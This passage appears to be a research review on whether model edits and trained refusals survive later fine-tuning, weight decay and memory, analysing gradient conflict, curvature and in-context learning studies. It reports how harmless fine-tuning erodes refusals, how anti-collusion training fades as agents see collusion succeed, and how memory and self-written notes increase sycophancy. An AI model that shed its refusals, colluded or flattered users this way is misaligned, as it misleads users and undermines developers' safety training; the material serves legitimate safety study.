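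"Microsoft" never returned to the top three, and other lost edits were also usually replaced by a different answer of the same kind, not the original one. Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning shifted activations at nearly a right angle to the edit's own shift, so the training did not simply reverse the edit. This still counts as erosion, because the model gives the edited answer less often. An edit against sycophancy could fade in the same way if the model stopped correcting users and started evading their questions. A developer who watched only for a return to flattery would miss the change.

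These edits may have disappeared partly because they were false and conflicted with the rest of the model's knowledge. A model edited to name Apple as the maker of Windows Mobile still associates the product with Microsoft in many other ways. But this conflict can't be the only reason, because the edits to Llama 2 on zsRE were true and mostly disappeared too.

Even adding more facts can remove earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes adding facts to a model one after another with ROME and with MEMIT. The model forgot earlier edits gradually at first, and with MEMIT it began to forget them catastrophically after about 1,400 edits. It forgot ROME's edits almost three times as often as MEMIT's.

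### Why an unused direction may not be safe

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because the method writes them in directions that other text hardly uses. The loss on the fine-tuning data therefore barely depends on the weights in those directions. If those weights drift, the model does no worse on its new task, so training doesn't correct the drift.

However, training should also change a layer little along directions that the training data don't use. The gradient for a layer's weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal from later layers. A plain gradient step therefore changes the matrix only along the inputs the layer receives during training. If a key is at right angles to all of them, training doesn't change the matrix's output for that key. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021)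 use this to protect old skills by confining new learning to directions that earlier tasks did not need.

This protection has gaps for AlphaEdit's null space, because the method finds unused directions from Wikipedia facts, and commonsense questions may use some of them. LoRA also weakens the protection, because it can disturb a fact whose key resembles nothing in the training data. It adds a product BA to the weights, and in the standard setup A starts random and B starts at zero. After one plain gradient step on an input x, the change in the output for another input n is proportional to (Ax)·(An) instead of x·n, which is generally not zero even when x and n are at right angles. When A projects onto eight dimensions, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the output for such an n typically changes about 35% as much as the output for an equally long x.

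The matrix itself may not be where the damage happens. Cheng and colleagues gave Llama 2 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact and then trained only some of its layers, using DoRA, a variant of LoRA:

| Layers trained afterwards | Success of the edits |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| All | 56.9% |
| Only the edited layers | 57.8% |
| Only the other layers | 60.3% |

In the table above, which uses the Llama 2 figures from the appendix to the paper's 2025 version, training only the unedited layers preserves slightly more edits than training all of them. The main text of that version concludes the opposite, but it compares Llama 2's results with figures that the appendix lists under GPT-2 XL.

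Freezing the edited layers saves very few edits, though. AlphaEdit's changes to those layers stayed intact, but the success rate still fell by 39 points, so drift in unused directions cannot have caused the loss. Training must have altered either the keys that reach the edited layers or the way later layers use their output values.

Sensitivity to small changes in the keys could explain why AlphaEdit sometimes does worse than MEMIT. Suppose a key has two coordinates, ordinary keys vary only along the first, and Michael Jordan's key is (10, 0.1). To raise the output by 1, AlphaEdit can use only the second coordinate, so it needs a weight of 10 there. If later training moves that coordinate from 0.1 to 0.05, the edit loses half its effect. A weight of 0.1 on the first coordinate would also have raised the output by 1, but a shift of 0.05 in that coordinate would have changed the output by only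 0.005. Testing this conjecture would require tracking the keys of edited facts during fine-tuning.

Wen and Zhang had more success with freezing. When they trained only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edited facts survived as well as original ones. Their edit was in an early layer, so its key could not change. They also trained groups of five neighbouring layers, and the edits degraded most when the group was centred on the edited layer. Freezing layers to protect an edit also limits what the model can learn later.

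### The "only when" after these experiments

The edits often disappeared after fine-tuning on commonsense questions, which don't reward a model for forgetting a fact about somebody's mother tongue. Wen and Zhang had also filtered out nearly all the data that could. If "pointing against an edit" means rewarding the behaviour that the edit removed, these results refute the claim that later training undoes a factual edit only when it points against that edit.

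It remains an open question whether fine-tuning on unrelated data produces a training step that moves the model away from the edited answer. None of these researchers calculated the inner product between the fine-tuning gradient and the gradient of success on the edited facts. It may have been negative from the start because of shared weights, or it may have become negative later as the weights moved. Measurements of gradient direction and curvature in trained refusals help to assess the second possibility. The results show that a developer cannot work out the direction from the training data alone, because the same LoRA training on the same model left 94% of MEMIT's edits in place but only about half of AlphaEdit's.

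A goal edit could be more or less durable than a factual edit. A factual edit depends on a single subject's key, which unrelated training may never use, so nothing restores the edit if it weakens. An edit that makes a model correct false claims affects its replies to many prompts, some of which will probably come up in later training. If that training rewards corrections, it can repair accidental damage to the edit. If it consists only of requests for code, it would do little to restore the edit, much as with a factual edit.

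These experiments also trained models on text or answers that somebody else had written, whereas a product like Composer learns from rewards on its own responses, which may disturb other behaviour by a different amount. The editing methods differ too, since O'Brien and colleagues made their edit against sycophancy by training selected neurons, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning of one layer than to ROME or AlphaEdit. In Wen and Zhang's Llama 3 results, edits made by fine-tuning one layer survived better than ROME's but not as well as the model's original knowledge.

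## Whether gradient conflict explains the loss of trained refusals

Researchers have not made the relevant gradient measurements for factual edits, but they have made them for chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Further training on harmless data, such as maths problems, often weakens these refusals. Like an internal goal edit, refusal training installs a broad tendency that later learning may undo, but it does so by adjusting the whole model through ordinary training.

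Researchers disagree about whether *gradient conflict* causes the loss of trained refusals. Two objectives conflict when the directions that improve them have a negative inner product, so a small step that improves one worsens the other. If refusals faded only under harmless training that conflicts with them, the claim that only an opposing gradient erodes an edit would look much stronger.

### Conflict during maths and code training

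Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three open chat models on school maths problems or on database queries. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes through the maths data and to 14.5% after twenty. With the database queries, it rose to 28.5% after five passes and to 45% after twenty.

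At each training step, they compared the gradient for the task with the gradient for refusing a harmful request. They used cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The similarity was strongly negative when the training data were harmful. They call it mostly negative for maths and code, although it oscillated around zero. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, likewise found conflict in a large fraction of steps when they trained on film reviews, and *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a consistently negative similarity when a quarter of the data is harmful.

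Refusals can improve overall even when the cosine similarity is negative on most steps, because cosine similarity ignores the size of each step's effect. Suppose 60 steps each lower a model's refusal score by 1 point and 40 steps each raise it by 2. The score ends 20 points higher even though most steps lower it.

Zhang and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from removing the conflict. At every step, their method computes the refusal gradient from a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant declines. If the inner product of the refusal and task gradients is zero or positive, the method takes the task step unchanged. If it is negative, the method finds the main directions of the refusal gradient in each weight matrix and removes the task gradient's components along them.

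This costs the task little because refusal gradients are concentrated in few directions. In Llama, the ten largest directions account for 85% of the refusal gradient's squared length, but only 45% of the maths gradient's and 35% of the code gradient's. A single refusal example is enough because its main directions largely overlap with those computed from a full batch. After five passes through the data, the attack success rates were as follows:

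| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with conflict removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral, maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% |
| Mistral, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% |

Llama learned maths almost as well with the conflict removed, scoring 84.7% instead of 84.9%.

Refusals did not fade in these runs once the method had removed the conflicting parts of the task gradient, which is good evidence that gradient conflict causes the loss. But the method does more than cancel damage. Cancelling damage alone would have left Mistral's attack success near 23.6%, and it fell below 5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the task gradient happened to support refusals on some steps, and their method kept those steps in full. A method that removes the opposing parts of the gradient and keeps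 the supporting ones will tend to make refusals stronger than they were at the start.

The result also doesn't show when the conflict arose. The method checks for conflict at every step, so it would protect refusals equally well whether the conflict existed from the start or developed during training.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, had less success with removing directions. They identified the directions in which earlier alignment training had changed a model's weights most. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths mixed with 20% harmful examples and deleted the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who used the refusal gradient at the current weights and intervened only when it conflicted with the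 task. Refusals may now depend on different directions from those in which alignment training moved the weights.

### Harmless examples with little conflict

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether refusals survive training on data that conflict with them as little as possible. The study used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the standard chat model and two given extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The extra training reduced attack success from 6.2% in the standard model to 0%.

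They then took Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, and ranked its examples by how closely each one's gradient resembled the gradient from harmful training data. They fine-tuned each model on the 100 examples with the least resemblance, and compared the result with training on 100 random examples. They also repeated the test with a ranking method from another research group. Attack success afterwards was:

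| Version of the model | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting | 100 least conflicting, other ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra training on 256 refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra training on 10,000 refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how much trained refusals degrade but is not necessary for the damage. The first claim is reasonably well supported. Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 percentage points. It increased the damage in the sixth, but that result may be due to chance because each condition had only two random seeds.

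The second half doesn't follow, because a ranking shows only which examples conflict less than others. If every example in Alpaca conflicts somewhat with refusals, so do the 100 at the bottom of the list. Guo and colleagues report no absolute values that would rule this out, and it is plausible because Alpaca's examples nearly always answer the request. Training on them makes the model more likely to open any reply with an answer, and on a harmful request that opening competes with a refusal.

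Harmless data can also conflict with refusals more directly. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training on ordinary harmless data left the model's harmfulness near its starting level, while training on harmless requests that the model initially tended to refuse raised it much more.

The ranking also measures conflict with refusals only indirectly. It compares each example with training that teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, and the gradient from that training need not be the exact opposite of the refusal gradient. A better test would calculate the inner product of the refusal gradient and the first weight update from the 100 low-conflict examples. If that update were neutral or favoured refusals, and refusals still collapsed, that would show that conflict at the start is not necessary for the collapse.

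The size of the weight changes matters too. Guo and colleagues' main runs updated every weight for 25 steps at a fairly high learning rate. Training the standard model this way on 100 Alpaca examples lowered its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss of almost a third of its advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. After 5,000 examples, it scored 28%. The researchers describe the early loss of general ability as mild, but training this disruptive could damage many behaviours at once.

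With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the standard model's attack success at 2.4% and its MMLU score almost unchanged, but 5,000 examples raised attack success to 44.8%. Zhang and colleagues' maths training used a lower learning rate, and attack success was only 7.6% after about 580 steps. The data and the judges also differed, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference. Still, predicting how much an edit will erode requires knowing more than the gradient's direction.

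For one of the models, the damage resembled the erosion of an edit quite closely. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the extra training on 10,000 refusals had raised the model's refusal rate from 44.8% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered it to 47.0%, erasing about 95% of the gain.

### Why refusals return so easily

Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing. If they are right, a model can stop refusing while keeping most of the mechanism that produced its refusals.

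One piece of evidence comes from decoding the activations after each layer as if they were the model's final output. In the fine-tuned model, words that begin a refusal still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin an answer rose earlier and ended higher, so the model complied.

The researchers also used the Fisher information to measure how sensitive the model's probability of refusing is to small weight changes. In one matrix of the final layer, fine-tuning on 100 examples made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive in the most sensitive direction. In a comparison model trained on science questions, sensitivity in the same place rose by a factor of only 1.2. This shows a change in the last layers but does not establish that the change caused the loss of refusals.

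To test what causes the loss of refusals, the researchers copied activations from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one, at the point where the model chooses the first word of its reply. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The model computes the first word's probabilities from that output alone, so copying it should restore almost everything, wherever in the network the damage lies. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's late layers override a refusal that is still forming.

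Refusals also came back with very little training. Ten examples of refusals brought attack success to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without any further training, forcing the reply to begin with an apology reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256. Almost any language model that has just written "I'm sorry" will tend to continue with a refusal, so this test alone is weak evidence that the earlier training survived. The difference between the two models is better evidence, and suggests that the longer refusal training had a more lasting effect.

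Ten examples could also have taught the model to refuse too readily. Guo and colleagues tested its knowledge and reading after recovery, but these tests would not show whether it had begun to decline harmless requests.

Routing and gradient conflict can both explain the loss of refusals, because routing describes which part of the model's computation changed and conflict describes which way training pushed the weights. If training on harmless answers makes the model more likely to use the words that open an answer, and the late layers then favour those words on harmful requests too, the training both conflicts with refusals and damages their routing.

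The routing account suggests that the behaviour produced by an internal goal edit could disappear while most of the edit remained in the weights. If so, mixing a few examples of that behaviour into the later training might preserve it. But the old behaviour may be just as easy to revive, because an edit also tends to leave most of the old mechanism in place.

### How training can bend towards refusals

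Guo and colleagues attribute much of the damage to generic drift, but a random change to the weights would hardly affect refusals. Suppose refusals depend on 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights. On average, only one eight-millionth of a random step's squared length lies along those directions. Training that destroys refusals in 25 steps must therefore move the weights along them far more than random steps would.

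Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show how the curvature of the training objective could cause this even if the first step avoids the sensitive directions entirely.

A model with two weights, x and y, is enough to show the effect. Suppose refusals depend only on x and are best at x = 0, so that the refusal loss is x²/2. The later task has the loss xy − y, and both weights start at zero. At the start, the task gradient is (0, −1), so training raises y and leaves x unchanged. But the slope of the task loss along x is y, so once y has grown, training also pushes x down, away from the value that is best for refusals.

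The training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. While t is small, y is about t, x is about −t²/2 and the refusal loss is about t⁴/8. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies x by 4, from −0.005 to −0.02, and the refusal loss by 16, from 0.0000125 to 0.0002.

The same thing can happen in a model with billions of weights. If g is the gradient of the task loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature, the weights move by approximately

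θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g.

The first term is the straight-line movement, and the second is the bend. Springer and colleagues assume that refusals depend on a small set of sensitive directions and that g has almost no component along them, while Hg has a substantial one. They measure displacement along the sensitive directions with extra weight for the more sensitive ones. If the component of Hg is at least γ on this scale, the displacement is at least

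γt²/2 − εt − (terms of order t³),

where ε represents the small overlap between g and the sensitive directions. The refusal loss grows with the square of the displacement, so once the first term dominates, the lower bound on the loss is about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. A developer might therefore see almost no damage for a while and then a rapid decline.

The result applies only early in training, and it depends on Springer and colleagues' assumption that the model's refusals are already optimal when fine-tuning begins. At an optimum, the refusal gradient is zero, so a small step in any direction leaves the refusal loss unchanged to first order. The assumption therefore settles much of the dispute in advance, because it means that no training data, however harmful, could conflict with refusals at the start.

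Real refusals are unlikely to be exactly optimal, and a small imperfection can add more to the refusal loss than the bend does. Suppose that, in the two-weight model, each unit increase in y also adds 0.001 to the refusal loss. The loss is then about 0.001t + t⁴/8, and the first-order term is larger until t = 0.2. The paper's appendix replaces the optimality assumption with a weaker condition, but that condition also rules out a first-order term, because it fails if some small weight change would improve refusals at a steady rate.

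The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. Springer and colleagues approximate the refusal loss by a quadratic formula whose error can be of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times as large at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the bound in the period the law is meant to describe. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its refusal loss is exactly quadratic. Fourth-power growth is plausible more generally, but it needs a more careful proof.

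The experiments did not test this either. Measuring Hg in a large model took too much computation, and the researchers report harmfulness only at the end of training, so their results cannot show how it grew over time. They found that refusals depend on relatively few directions, and they calculated how far each completed training run had moved the weights along them. This score mostly distinguished damaging datasets from harmless ones when they updated every weight, but not when they used LoRA.

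Their results show that the effect of a dataset depends on the model. They fine-tuned two small models on the same kind of data, 100 random school maths problems, and scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. With LoRA, Qwen3 1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama 3.2 3B's went from 1.11 to 1.10. The learning rates also differed, but nobody could have predicted the outcome from the maths problems alone.

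Curvature can create gradient conflict. In the two-weight example, the task does not conflict with refusals at the start. An instant later, x is slightly below zero, so raising x would improve refusals, but training on the task still lowers x. The inner product of the two improvement directions is then about −t³/2, and this conflict causes all the damage to refusals in this example.

This may be why Zhang and colleagues' method works. A developer who measured the conflict only at the start would find none to remove, but this method checks at every step and removes the conflict as it appears. However, Zhang and colleagues prove only that their method limits the damage, because curvature can still raise the refusal loss within a single step, by an amount that grows with the square of the learning rate. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, while their experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling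 could reintroduce some of the conflict.

### Weight decay

Weights can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the data. Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the shrinking is separate from the gradient step and multiplies each weight by

1 − ηλ,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical strength in language-model training. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) describes weight decay as setting how quickly a model's weights forget earlier updates. In principle, it could wear away an edit even if every gradient were zero.

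At the learning rates common in fine-tuning, this takes far too long to matter. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999999. After 10,000 steps, they retain

0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

of their original size, a loss of about 1%. The change that an edit made would take about 693,000 steps to halve. If the developer applies the same decay to the whole model, the other weights shrink in the same proportion, so the edit doesn't even become smaller relative to them.

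An edit stored in LoRA matrices could be an exception. Developers often train these matrices at higher learning rates, such as the 0.0002 that Guo and colleagues used. If training continued on the same matrices at that rate, with a weight decay of 0.1, each of the two matrices would shrink by about 18% in 10,000 steps. Their product, which is the edit, would shrink by about 33%, while the frozen weights stayed the same. Unless the gradients restored the edit, the model would drift back towards its unedited behaviour.

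In most cases, new learning probably removes old learning much sooner than weight decay does. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports how quickly a model lost the advantage it gained from test questions added to its training data. At each of four weight decay strengths, the model forgot faster than the decay alone would predict, and it forgot even without any decay. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 25,000 more training steps on ordinary data removed 87% of the advantage.

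### Three meanings of "points against"

The claim that later training weakens an edit only when that training conflicts with the edit can mean three things, and the evidence from refusals bears on each differently.

Gradient conflict may mean that the training objective rewards the old behaviour. In this sense, later training can undo an edit without gradient conflict, as factual edits already showed. Refusals confirm this, because training on maths problems weakened them even though the problems contained no harmful requests.

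It may instead mean that the first gradient opposes the edit. This is a better test because it also detects damage that comes through shared weights, and the study of insecure code showed that it can predict quite a lot. But the two-weight example is a counterexample to "only when", because refusals get worse there even though the first gradient is neutral.

Refusals can get worse even if the first gradient is favourable. If raising y reduced the refusal loss by 0.001 per unit instead of increasing it, refusals would improve at first, but after t = 0.2 they would be worse than at the start. How often this happens in real models is unknown, because Guo and colleagues did not establish that the conflict was zero and Springer and colleagues did not measure the bend. The examples prove only that a measurement at the start cannot guarantee an edit will last.

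Finally, the claim may mean that training opposes the edit on balance along its whole path. Let G(θ) be any smooth measure of the edited behaviour, such as the average log-probability of a refusal. Its total change during training is

G(θ(T)) − G(θ(0)) = ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇G(θ(t)), θ′(t)⟩ dt,

where θ′(t) is the direction and speed at which the weights move at time t. The right-hand side adds up the pushes that training gives the behaviour at every moment. If the behaviour has weakened, the sum must be negative. The two-weight example confirms this, since adding up pushes of −t³/2 gives −t⁴/8, exactly the amount by which refusals got worse.

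With this meaning, "only when" is almost true by definition. The gradient alone could still give the wrong sign, because θ′(t) includes everything that moves the weights, such as weight decay and AdamW's rescaling. Attack success rates are also not smooth, because a judge marks each reply as harmful or not. Many small changes in probability may therefore have no visible effect until the model's most likely reply switches.

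No counterexample can refute this version of the claim, but it can't be used to predict the result of training, because nobody can add up the pushes until training is over. It is useful during training, when a developer can keep a running total and stop training or change the data if the total starts to fall. Zhang and colleagues' method relies on the same kind of repeated measurement, since it corrects each step without having to predict the final result.

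## Learning through memory while the weights stay fixed

A chatbot that learns only through memory keeps any edit to its weights, since no gradient updates change them. Its behaviour can still change, because memory adds past conversations, actions or rewards to the prompt.

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes the version of this with rewards, called in-context reinforcement learning. The model chooses an action A according to

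A ~ π_θ(S, C),

where S is the current situation, θ the weights and C the context, which grows with each attempt. Since θ is fixed, any improvement must come from C.

An edit and a memory can have opposite effects on behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats an edit to activations as changing the probability the model assigns to a kind of behaviour before it sees any evidence. Examples in the prompt add evidence, and the two effects add up in log-odds. In an earlier example, an edit cut flattery from 60% to 5%, a change of −3.35 in log-odds. On this account, a memory that added 3.35 would bring flattery back to 60% with the edit fully in place. Edits to weights may combine with memory differently.

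### A tool habit that faded in five rounds

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether memory can wear away a trained habit. They trained two versions of the small open model Qwen3-4B to solve maths problems by writing and running code. They used GRPO with a bonus for using code to train one version, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, to train the other. Both habits came from ordinary training rather than an internal edit, so the results apply to edits only by analogy.

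The researchers then froze the weights and gave the models rounds of easy arithmetic. A correct answer earned 1.2, running code cost 0.7 and reasoning without it cost 0.2. The model could reliably solve these problems unaided, so using code earned 0.5 less. Before each new choice, the model had to draw a lesson from its record of past rewards. The test was how often it then used code on 157 hard problems:

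| Version of Qwen3-4B | No easy rounds | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 | Accuracy, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 45.2% | 52.9% | 32.5% | 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| DPO | 59.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% | 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 26.8% | 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The GRPO version's tool use fell from 57.3% to 17.2%. After a single easy round, it was already below the 45.2% the model had shown before any tool training. But the version without tool training also drifted, so the memory was not simply reversing what training had added. The DPO version kept a small lead over the version without tool training throughout.

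It is less clear whether the rewards discouraged tool use on the hard problems. According to the paper, a correct hard answer earned 5. Using code reduced the reward by 0.5, so it was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The GRPO version lost 14 points of accuracy as its tool use fell by 40, or about 0.35 correct answers for each use of code it gave up. If the missing code caused the whole loss, each omission gave up about 1.75 in reward to avoid a reduction of 0.5. In that case, the model had wrongly applied what it learned on easy problems to hard ones, much as training on one kind of prompt can affect others through shared weights.

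But the sample prompt in the paper's appendix, which includes an olympiad problem, gives a reward of only 1.2 for a correct answer. With that reward, the model would lose about 0.42 by giving up code but gain 0.5, so it would have been right to stop using it. The prompt also instructs the model to maximise reward and requires it to learn from past rewards, which a chatbot's memory feature normally does not. The experiment shows that memory can override a trained habit within a few rounds, but this probably happens more slowly in ordinary use.

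### The same training under opposite feedback

A second experiment by Han, Xiong and colleagues is a better test of whether learning undoes or strengthens the edit, because the training stays fixed while the feedback changes. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B, trained with DPO or GRPO not to collude, each decide whether to join a collusive scheme. If enough of them join, everyone's capital grows by 20%. If too few join, those who did lose 20% and the others keep what they had. After each of three rounds, each agent sees the others' choices and the outcome.

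Collusion rose from round to round when two or four colluders were enough for success, but fell, often to near zero, when six or eight were needed. At a threshold of four, GRPO training had cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate then climbed again. In one such game, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Increasing the payoff for success had less effect than changing the threshold.

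The agents had the same training in every case, so the training cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. This supports reading the claim broadly, as covering any learning signal and not only gradients.

But the reward gap would not always have predicted the direction. In a successful round, an agent that didn't collude earned as much as one that did, and in a failed round it earned more. Colluding benefits an agent only if its own choice takes the group over the threshold. If the threshold is four and each of the other seven agents colludes independently with a probability of 35.7%, colluding lowers an agent's expected capital by about 5%. The agents still colluded more, apparently because they had seen it work for the group.

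"Collusion" is also a harsh word for what they did. The choice in the sample prompt is whether to invest in a shared pool, and a successful investment harms nobody in the game. A model that learns to cooperate here no longer behaves as it was trained to, but it hasn't necessarily become less trustworthy.

Memory did not override every trained disposition. In a third experiment, agents bargained over quantities such as a city's night-time noise limit, and each agent's role required it to push for a higher or lower number. Over six rounds, the untrained model increasingly made proposals that went against its role, while the version trained with DPO to follow its role still followed it nearly all the time.

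### Imitation without reward

Memory may influence a model mainly through the actions it records rather than the rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave Qwen-3.5-9B records of its earlier attempts at coding problems and a text-based science game. The records improved its results, and most of the improvement remained when the researchers inverted the rewards so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best. Randomizing or removing the rewards made almost no difference.

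They also gave six models fixed sets of records for coding problems. True rewards helped more than both inverted and random ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. Showing Qwen its old programs without any rewards raised the rate at which it repeated one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%.

If dispositions work the same way, a memory full of flattering replies would counteract an edit against sycophancy, even if users had rated those replies badly. Honest corrections in memory would reinforce the edit, and since a successfully edited model produces mostly corrections, its own record would tend to preserve the edit.

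Imitation could explain much of the decline in tool use, because the easy rounds would have filled the record with solutions that used no code. It explains the collusion game less well, because most of the GRPO-trained agents initially refused to collude at a threshold of four, so copying the majority would have reduced collusion. Kwon and colleagues studied raw records, whereas Han, Xiong and colleagues made the model state lessons from its rewards, which may have given the rewards more influence. Repeating the tool experiment with inverted rewards would help distinguish the two explanations.

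### Memory and sycophancy

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Later experiments found that memory increased sycophancy in many models, by widely varying amounts.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

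Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. The profiles raised these rates by about 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. They did not significantly change the rates for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Giving the first three models the full conversations instead raised their rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for much of their larger effect.

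Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a profile's effect on agreement depends on whom it describes. Using synthetic users, they gave 14 models messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. A profile of the user placed just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of somebody else barely changed it. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context.

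A user profile can push a model towards agreement by showing what the user would like to hear, even though it contains no rewards and need not praise flattery. A developer who looked only for feedback that rewards flattery would therefore miss this way a profile can counteract an edit.

Stored beliefs can also change answers to factual questions that don't mention them. In a typical case from *MemSyco-Bench*, by Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), the model must answer whether the Great Wall is visible from space, after the user has said in an earlier conversation that their school taught them it was. Qwen3-8B gave the user's preferred answer 27% of the time without memory, and 44–65% of the time with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. The rate for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 19% to 32–43%.

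Some agents write their own notes, and these can carry flattery into later chats. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, had users make dubious claims to 16 models in one chat and then ask related questions in a new one. The agents could carry information over only through notes they had chosen to write. By the paper's measure, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. For the newest models, the figures were 40.8% and 16.8%.

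Agents might save the claims they already find convincing, so the notes may not cause the whole difference. But when the researchers compared runs of the same task, saving the claim still went with a 28-point increase. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled preference or a fact.

An edit against sycophancy could help at this earlier stage. When the agent challenged the claim in the first chat, later answers relied on it 21.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% when the agent had agreed to remember or apply it. An edited model that challenges more claims would probably write fewer misleading notes for itself. But this is a correlation, and Mao and colleagues did not test an edited model.

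Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, came closest to doing so. They edited the activations of four open models to push them away from sycophancy, then tested them on MemSyco-Bench with the memories left alone, filtered, reworded or removed. None of the 600 comparisons with the unedited models showed a significant reduction in sycophancy. In one of the more promising cases, Llama 3.1 8B with filtered memories had a sycophancy rate of 35.8% without the edit and 31.3% with it, a difference that could be chance.

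The edit also produced no significant reduction in sycophancy when the researchers removed the memories, so it may have been ineffective from the start. The result therefore does not show that memory undid a working edit. A proper test would first confirm that an edit reduces sycophancy with an empty memory, then add the same memories to the edited and unedited models and measure how much of the difference between them remains.

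### Clearing the memory

If a developer empties the memory and the weights have not changed, the model has the same policy it had at release, so the edited behaviour should return immediately and in full. If the model was trained on user feedback, deleting the feedback does not change the weights, so the developer has to restore an older copy of them or train the model again.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, found that disabling memory substantially reduced sycophancy. With memory on, the median failure rate across 18 models was about 97%. Ordinary users would see a far lower rate, because the researchers searched for cases that provoke failures and counted a case as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic.

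Clearing the memory also removes the useful information in it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested filters that let through only memories closely related to the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

Deleting only the harmful notes is difficult too. In a test by Mao and colleagues, the user asked one model twice to correct or delete a saved claim, and about 75% of the claims were still in its notes afterwards. But the agent's later answers relied on the claims no more often than in runs where it had saved nothing, perhaps because it had also recorded the correction. When several agents learn from a shared history, as in the collusion game, clearing one agent's private notes would not be enough.

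Because the drift depends on each user's memory, a developer who tests the model with an empty memory will find the edit intact, while long-standing users may see quite different behavior. Tests therefore need to include realistic memories, preferably ones built up over weeks of use.

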